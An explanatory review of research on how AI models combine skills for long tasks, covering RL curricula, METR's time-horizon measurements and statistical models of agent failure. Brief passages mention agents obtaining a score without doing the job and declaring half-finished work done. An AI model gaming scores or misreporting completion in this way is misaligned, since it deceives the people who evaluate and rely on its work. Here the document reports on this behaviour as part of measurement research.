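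In the experiments of Motwani and colleagues, the curriculum also improved the model's results on some problems that had not been linked together. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on individual word problems. The score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. The model got slightly worse at geometry and at predicting patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules.

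Two further results concern the cost of training on long tasks. Motwani and colleagues could replace some of the long chains with short ones without losing accuracy if they used more computing for training. *KLong* (2026) applied a curriculum to agents whose tasks exceed the usual limits on time and text. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on pieces cut from long records of work, then gave it RL with longer and longer time limits. The agent clearly beat strong rivals on very long tasks, but the developers also had to build an automatic system to produce the tasks and the scoring criteria.

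### Exploration and credit assignment

These chains became harder as well as longer, since each new problem added its own calculation. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated length from difficulty by using tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning, which differed only in how many actions an agent needed to succeed. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of finding any successful attempt (exploration) and of working out which steps earned the reward (credit assignment).

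The two obstacles need different remedies. Developers can ease exploration by starting with short tasks, as the curriculum does, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. Credit assignment remains difficult even when the model often succeeds, because training on a failed attempt makes its good steps less likely along with the bad one.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes one way this can go wrong. Agents that receive only an occasional reward at the end of an episode may settle into repeating the same safe actions. The survey also warns against assuming that doubling a task's length makes it harder to learn from by a fixed amount, because the noise also depends on the model and the task.

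One remedy is to give separate credit to the plan and to the actions that carry it out, so that a good plan isn't marked down for a clumsy action. *HiMAC* (2026) does this. Removing the separation lowered performance by 14.5% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and by 18% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the number of steps instead. They let agents use larger actions that bundle several small ones, and broke the overall goal into smaller goals. Both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The bundled actions resemble the chunks people form through practice, except that the researchers supplied them ready-made.

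According to the plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. This is some of the best evidence that models can combine shorter skills without training on the longer task, though the longer tasks followed exactly the same rules as the shorter ones.

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small Qwen model learned through fine-tuning to complete every four-step workflow in the test, but it completed only a quarter of the eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. When the model was given all the correct earlier steps and asked only for the next action, its choices on steps after the fourth were correct 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% in sixteen-step ones.

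The researchers had removed the model's earlier mistakes, so those mistakes can't explain these errors. The model was worse at individual decisions that came late in a long task. It also had more accumulated material to look through at later steps, and the study did not separate this effect from that of length. The model could learn the longer workflows when it trained on them directly.

### The shape of a problem

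Two problems of the same length can also differ in how their parts fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this with Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Unlike the string functions and the word-problem chains, a Countdown puzzle doesn't show which steps to take or in what order, so the model must work out how to split it up.

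Park and colleagues used RL to train Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five and six. The models solved 68% to 75% of the five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of the six-number ones, by a generous measure that counts a puzzle as solved if any of 32 tries is correct. The smallest model soon produced most of the possible kinds of five-number solution at least once, but took much longer to produce them reliably.

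Park and colleagues tested new combinations without adding length by removing from training every puzzle whose solution used the pattern *A* ÷ *B* + *C*, including the four-number puzzles that extended it. Before RL, the model could write expressions with this pattern but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. After RL, it used them correctly, first in three-number puzzles and later in four-number ones, although it had not practised the pattern in either. It had learned from practice on other patterns when to use this one, which is closer to combining skills than repeating a familiar step more times is.

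Whether a model mastered a pattern depended heavily on the pattern's shape. The solution (9 − 3) × (2 + 2) = 24 is balanced, because two small calculations meet in the last step. The expression 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 = 16 is left-heavy, because most of the calculation comes before the last operation. The solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 is right-heavy, because the calculation in the bracket, which comes to one third, follows the division sign. The model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "8 ÷" before it writes the calculation that justifies it.

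Models learned balanced patterns first. When the last operation was division, the smallest model's four-number answers were right 88% of the time if they were balanced, 77% if left-heavy and 61% if right-heavy. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. The gap between shapes narrowed as models got larger, so it may almost disappear in much larger ones. Models trained by fine-tuning learned the shapes in a different order, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from RL and partly from the puzzles.

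Park and colleagues looked for the same effect in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes formal proofs. Of the proofs it studied before RL, 35% had most of the work in the later part. After RL, only 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same theorems did. On another set of theorems, 13% of its proofs did, compared with about a third of the reference solutions. This is weak evidence, because the researchers examined a finished model and couldn't rule out other causes. If the effect is real, it matters for long projects, which often require early commitments. For example, an engineer designing a software library has to decide how other programs will call it before writing most of the code behind it.

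Countdown also provides the clearest case of combining skills across subjects. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic steps of Countdown without any RL on the puzzle, and it solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. A copy that also had RL on single string functions solved about 20%, and a copy whose RL included nested string functions solved 35%. A model that had practised nested functions but never learned the basic steps of Countdown failed completely. The best model solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles.

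### How the results compare with the three answers

The simple form of free composition fails for small models. Models that got the parts right 83% to 90% of the time did far worse on combinations than they would have if their errors were independent, and more practice on the parts hardly changed this. Models that have already practised many multi-step problems do better. For example, Xu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model solved 70% of chains of three without any special training.

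Training on pairs of functions helped models solve chains of three and four, which also contradicts the whole-task practice view that models must train on tasks as long as the ones they will face. But the benefit shrank quickly as the chains got longer. Yuan and colleagues' model solved 64% of pairs, which would mean 80% accuracy on each function if errors were independent. At that rate it should have solved 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four, but it solved about 30% and 15%. A developer who wants reliable work at a given length would still need to train the model on some tasks close to that length.

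The shared-elements answer fits best, if carrying an intermediate result forward counts as an element. This would explain why training on nested string functions helped with arithmetic puzzles. It also fits Elio's finding that practice on one calculation helped volunteers with the next, even when all the steps were different. As the first section noted, the answer's weakness is that a supporter can always add an element after seeing the result.

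The dependency-graph experiments give stronger evidence on this point. Before testing, the researchers named three demands that single operations don't include: repeating a step correctly many times, switching between operations, and merging separate results. As they added these demands, practice on single operations helped less. In people, too, practising parts separately works better when the parts follow one another than when they must work together. In the September 2026 experiments, practice on whole sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that required skills the models had not practised, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree.

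### When nobody names the parts

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the parts and taught them beforehand, and the question showed the model how they connected. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the model work out more of this from examples in the prompt, without adjusting its parameters. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each with its opposite", so "\* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words meant "swap them", so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". The right answer to "\* Rich Humble #", which combines the two, is "Proud Poor".

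Liu and colleagues tested 12 openly available models on tasks like this. Examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate skills usually lowered the score. The average accuracy of one Llama model fell by 7.5% when the examples of each skill increased from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they made this mistake more often when given more examples of that operation. Writing out the intermediate step in the examples didn't reliably help. The models did better when each single-skill example showed which step of the combined task it belonged to.

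This resembles the tumour puzzle, in which students knew the general's solution but needed a hint to use it. The labels in the rewritten examples gave the models a similar hint. Many of the models were old or small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how often the strongest models make this mistake. But it shows that a model can have every skill a task needs and still fail to recognise, even when given examples, that the task calls for two of them.

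In the puzzle games in *Witness* (2026), the player also has to discover the rules by trying things out. The researchers used RL to train Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on games with basic rules. This training improved their play on games with new rules as well. Scores on these games and on games that combined familiar rules started at different levels but converged as training continued, which suggests that the models were learning how to investigate a game as well as particular rules. The larger model learned to plan more carefully before acting and to drop more of its earlier guesses about the rules, while the smaller one kept adding guesses that didn't help.

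In these games, the player still has a clear aim, completing the level, and a program records whether it has done so. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, describes failures that such tests can't easily produce, such as drifting from the original goal or declaring a half-finished job done. A word-problem chain ends at a numbered last question, so it is clear when the task is finished. An engineer improving a software library has to decide when it is good enough, and none of these experiments gave a model practice in making that decision.

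## How long a task AI can finish

Experiments with small models and artificial puzzles let researchers control what a model has practised, but they don't show how well the strongest models do realistic work. METR takes models that companies have already trained, gives them software engineering and machine learning tasks, and estimates how long a task each one can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this method in 2025. METR has since applied it to more than 30 models, and many forecasts of AI progress now start from its results.

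### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The original set had 170 tasks. A person needs between one and 30 seconds for 66 of them, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a file of commands. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are research problems in machine learning that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does. An engineer might do a job like that during the month on the software library, but here METR has already defined what counts as an improvement.

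METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. For the original set of tasks, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the square root of 1 × 4. On tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR leaves the failures out of the average. Its researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no measured times.

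Next, METR gives an agent built on the model the same instructions that the people got. The agent tries each task six to eight times. A program scores every attempt, and METR turns the score into a pass or a fail. For most tasks, the pass mark is the target the people were trying to reach. For the research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent got the score without doing the job.

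The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and fails:

*p* = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no one family dominates the fit.

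Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, make the curve easier to read. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and *β* is 1, its odds of finishing a half-hour task are 2 ÷ 0.5, or four to one, which is an 80% chance. Its chance is 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task, and 20% on an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so a smaller *β*, which makes the curve flatter, gives a wider gap between the two horizons. METR found in 2025 that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

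An agent with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks could solve each task half the time, or always solve half of them and never solve the others. GPT-5's results were somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

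### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Its o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. METR later enlarged its set to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models on that set, each with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true value probably lies).

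| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

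METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its calculation that made every curve slightly too flat, and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The other figures in the table date from before this correction, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

Even people who follow these measurements closely underestimated the pace. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon more than twice as long.

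By May the tasks had become too easy. METR estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably above that length. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the range tested, so the estimate depends on the formula used to extend the curve.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks called TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish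 tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). If a working week is 40 hours, that would be about 70,000 times GPT-2's horizon.

Growth has also sped up. The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, give or take about 19%. The 80% horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. When METR compared its original and enlarged sets, it found the doubling times below.

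| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Faisal gives the current pace as a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

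The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the estimated growth between them was faster. METR had previously applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs that programmers had reported in open-source software. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those bugs, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. One possible reason is that the SWE-bench time estimates assumed a programmer who already knew the project, and may have been too short for the easier bugs.

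### How far to trust the figures

There is the least evidence about the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for five of those 31, and none takes more than 30 hours. The estimated range for Opus 4.6 is therefore very wide. At the lower end the model would be no better than Opus 4.5, and at the upper end it could do more than a week and a half of work.

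A few tasks can greatly change a recent model's estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Most of the difference came from a few of the eight-hour research problems. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate on one of these rose from 0% to 100%, and on three others it rose from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86%, and from 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

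Measures of how long tasks take people are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest horizons too long, because the tasks with the highest labels are likely to include many overestimates. If ten tasks all really take eight hours but their estimates range from three hours to 20, a model that finishes the task labelled "20 hours" will seem to have managed something much harder than it did.

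To see how much this matters, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half. METR considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The fitted curve can also produce odd results. METR changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Strong models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and under METR's formula such a failure is extremely unlikely unless the curve is fairly flat. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Removing them allowed the curve to fall more steeply.

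This also explains why the gap between the two horizons has widened. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while the 2025 paper had found a four- to sixfold gap. Other reasonable curves lower its 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise its 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% figure is probably more relevant to someone who wants an agent to finish a job without close supervision, and the best models METR has tested look much less impressive on it.

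Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. Taking account of failed human attempts also raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who failed would presumably have needed longer.

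Errors like these hardly affect the growth rate because they apply to every model. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, horizons of one hour and eight hours should be half an hour and four hours. The second is still eight times the first, so the models remain three doublings apart.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check. Stronger people would finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons, and of how fast horizons are growing, would then be too low.

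METR's two sets of tasks aren't independent checks on each other either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both. When the two sets give similar results, it is partly because they share these tasks.

### Whether human time is a good scale

The time a task takes a person is easy to understand, but it may not measure how hard the task is for a machine. A person might need half an hour to multiply two 20-digit numbers by hand, but a computer does it in far less than a millionth of a second. Likewise, some jobs that take people a long time may be easy for a language model, and some short ones nearly impossible.

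Human time predicted AI success fairly well on software tasks. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Human time is a much weaker predictor elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite METR's finding of little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. They also cite Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work.

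Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, also tested the scale on METR's own software tasks. METR's formula implies that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log *t*)

Here *α* is the ability of a particular AI, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The only condition on *f* is that longer tasks can't be easier on average. All the models share the same *f* and *β*, so the shape of the curve comes from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks.

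The curve is mostly close to a straight line, as METR assumed, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, about as hard for AI as tasks that take two minutes. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

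Nguyen and Fithian checked their method by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. It beat a METR-style fit on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and competing models. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't cast much doubt on the recent figures.

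They also compared METR's published horizons with *α*, their estimate of each model's ability. After they rescaled the two to match, the numbers were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. The chart's steady rise is real, but the minutes shown for its middle section are misleading.

Some critics object to any scale of this kind. They argue that a test score can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, and that a small step on a test may correspond to a huge step in usefulness. If they are right, "doubling every four months" reflects the tasks and the way of measuring time that METR chose as much as it reflects AI. Human time has an advantage over an ordinary test score, since an employer knows what a week of work costs, but only if the relation between time and difficulty stays the same as tasks get longer.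 Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should, and suggest that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond one day.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. When METR tested agents on changes to its own software, contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do what someone who knows a project well does in a day. An engineer who has maintained a software library for years might finish in an afternoon a task that METR would rate as a week long.

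### What the trend shows about combining skills

A horizon of many hours would be weak evidence of skill composition if an agent could reach it by doing many short jobs in a row, so METR chose tasks to avoid this. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. The typical long task is more like finding faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To finish such a task, an agent has to carry earlier results forward, which the small models in the training experiments had great difficulty doing.

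Early results suggested that combining steps was the main obstacle to finishing long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. METR staff also read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. The later model had apparently learned to notice when something went wrong and try another way, which is one of the general habits that combining skills freely relies on. But o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones.

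Other details in METR's data fit the shared-elements answer better. If one error rate per step explained an agent's failures, tasks of the same length would be about equally hard for it, and its results on any one task near its horizon would be mixed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under the METR-style fit, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should be all passes or all fails, but the actual share was 83%. So something other than length must decide much of the outcome, and one plausible factor is whether the agent has a particular skill the task requires.

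The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on the research problems could be an example. These problems all have the same rated length, and METR notes that they mostly involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. A model that learned how to optimise would improve on all of them at once, and its measured horizon would rise by hours, even if it got no better at other long tasks.

The horizon only summarises results, so it can't show which explanation is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. It also fitted a quite different formula, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time people take. The two formulas ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so a good fit to METR's curve is weak evidence about how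 a model solves long problems.

Nearly all the tasks behind the trend up to May 2026 also came with a program to score them, so the trend mainly describes tasks with clear goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, the main subjects of RL training. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML, a machine-learning test whose set-up has had less attention in RL, but there were too few earlier results to be sure.

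The greatest difficulty is that METR doesn't know what the models have practised. If a company trained a model only on tasks of up to an hour and METR then measured a horizon of 12 hours, that would be strong evidence for free composition. If the company had instead trained the model on thousands of 12-hour software projects, whole-task practice would predict the same horizon. Companies rarely publish the lengths of their training tasks, and the horizon has grown faster since 2024, about when they began to train heavily on agents' work.

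A developer could get much closer to an answer by training two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, one only on short tasks and the other on tasks of every length, and then comparing how long a task each can finish. The experiments with string functions and search trees did this on a small scale. Doing it with tasks as long as a working day would be expensive, because the developer would have to use a large training run on a model that might well be worse.

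## Why longer tasks are harder for AI: models and forecasts

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon finishes about half of the eight-hour tasks it tries. A 16-hour task may be little more than two eight-hour tasks in a row, but the agent has to succeed at both. If it has a 50% chance at each, it finishes both only a quarter of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this reasoning into a model of METR's results.

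### A constant failure rate

Ord assumed that a task is a long series of steps, that the agent has the same chance of a fatal error at each one, and that a single fatal error ruins the whole task. The chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is then:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord called it the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. The arithmetic is the same as for free composition in the first section, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Only the total length of the work matters, so the agent is equally likely to get through a 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

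In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. Because a lower failure rate lengthens every horizon in the same proportion, the 50% and 80% horizons should grow at the same pace, as METR had found. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

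Ord drew these curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which need an extra parameter. But the model overestimates success on shorter tasks. METR measured a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the model predicts, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the gap was tenfold. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 should have succeeded on 93% of 70-minute tasks if its failure rate were constant, but METR estimated 80%.

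People don't fit the constant-failure-rate model either. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### Whether the rate falls during a task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a formula that has one more number, *k*:

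*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer the agent has worked without failing, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. The table gives the chance of success these values imply for workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
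|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low *k* therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. Ord notes that *k* has hardly changed as models have improved. Newer models fail less often at every task length, but their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer.

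The choice of formula matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to ten minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 implies it only up to about 40 seconds. METR's formula gives yet another answer. According to Ord, its 99% horizons are 20 times longer than those from Hamilton's formula. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, so nobody knows how short a task must be for a leading agent to succeed at it 99% of the time.

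A falling failure rate is plausible. An agent that misreads its instructions goes wrong in the first few minutes, and one that has understood them and found a workable approach is already past much of the risk of failure. But the same curve can appear even if the failure rate never falls within any task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. An agent would then finish 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of nine-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but because nearly all the nine-hour successes come from easy tasks, it appears to fall from 29% of attempts in the first hour to 9% of surviving attempts in the ninth. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

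*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that every METR-style curve with a *β* of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from task to task, or even from failure rates that rise as the work goes on. More measurements of the same kind would therefore not show how failure rates change during a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on two-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once on four-hour tasks of the same difficulty per minute. If the rate falls, double successes should be rarer than that, and if it rises, they should be more common. For all five of the strongest models in METR's original set of tasks, and for nine out of ten in the enlarged set, double successes were significantly more common than single successes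 on tasks twice as long. When the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the result held for three of the five and none of the ten. These results are patchy evidence that failure rates rise within a task and no evidence that they fall.

Even this test assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a whole one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* checked that assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last answer by one listed number and adds another. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the shared steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains and 573 of 800 attempts at the long ones. In a repeat of the experiment, its error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. A second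 open model had an even wider gap on the shared steps.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. When the researcher restarted the chain at step 25 with the correct value filled in, the error rate dropped back to that of a short task. These are small models doing sums, and nobody has run the equivalent test on METR's tasks. But the result is a problem for any statistical model that assumes a fixed failure rate per step, because the same step became harder inside a longer task.

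### Missing skills

In Ord's model, steps fail by chance. Another explanation is that the agent can do some steps and can't do others. Suppose each software task consists of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool, and an agent has mastered 98% of the pool. It will finish about half of the tasks that have 34 subtasks, because the rest include at least one subtask it can't do. If it learns half of the subtasks it is missing, it will finish about half of the tasks that have 69. The formula is the same as Ord's, but here retrying a failed task doesn't help.

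When METR had agents repeat the same task, an agent's attempts all passed or all failed more often than they would by pure chance, which supports this explanation. But GPT-5 had mixed results on some tasks near its horizon, so some subtasks must be at the limit of an agent's ability, where it succeeds only on some attempts.

The subtask model also explains why the horizon might double steadily. The subtasks an agent still can't do are presumably those for which it has seen the fewest relevant examples, so each halving of the share it can't do should need several times as much data as the last. If it needs ten times as much, the horizon doubles whenever relevant training data grow tenfold. The trend in METR's chart would then continue only as long as companies can keep multiplying the practice they give their models, and would slow when their spending does. The trend would also differ by field,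 because a company can generate millions of programming exercises on its own computers but can't do the same for negotiations or surgery. Mastering the subtasks of one field should help in another only where the two share subtasks.

This is a statistical version of the shared-elements answer, and it has the same weakness. Nobody has listed the subtasks in the pool, and people can divide the same task into subtasks differently. Length is also an imperfect guide to how many different subtasks a task contains. Converting 200 files from one format to another might take a person a week, but the work involves little that is new after the first few files. An agent could therefore do well on some very long tasks without having mastered much more of the pool, which would look like a falling failure rate.

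The model also leaves out how the subtasks fit together. The small AI models in the chained-problem experiments could solve each problem but still failed to use one answer in the next problem. An engineer improving a software library could make ten changes that each work alone but together slow the library down. The model can account for this only by counting coordination as another subtask, which, unlike the others, would appear in nearly every long task.

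### A limited stock of long-task skills

If all long tasks share coordination as a subtask, learning it should greatly improve an AI's performance on them. A week-long software project calls for skills that a ten-minute repair doesn't, such as planning, keeping notes and noticing that an approach has stopped working. It is harder to name a skill that a ten-week project needs and a one-week project doesn't. If there are only a few such skills, an agent that has learned them all might be able to keep working for almost any length of time, and its horizon would rise sharply instead of doubling steadily.

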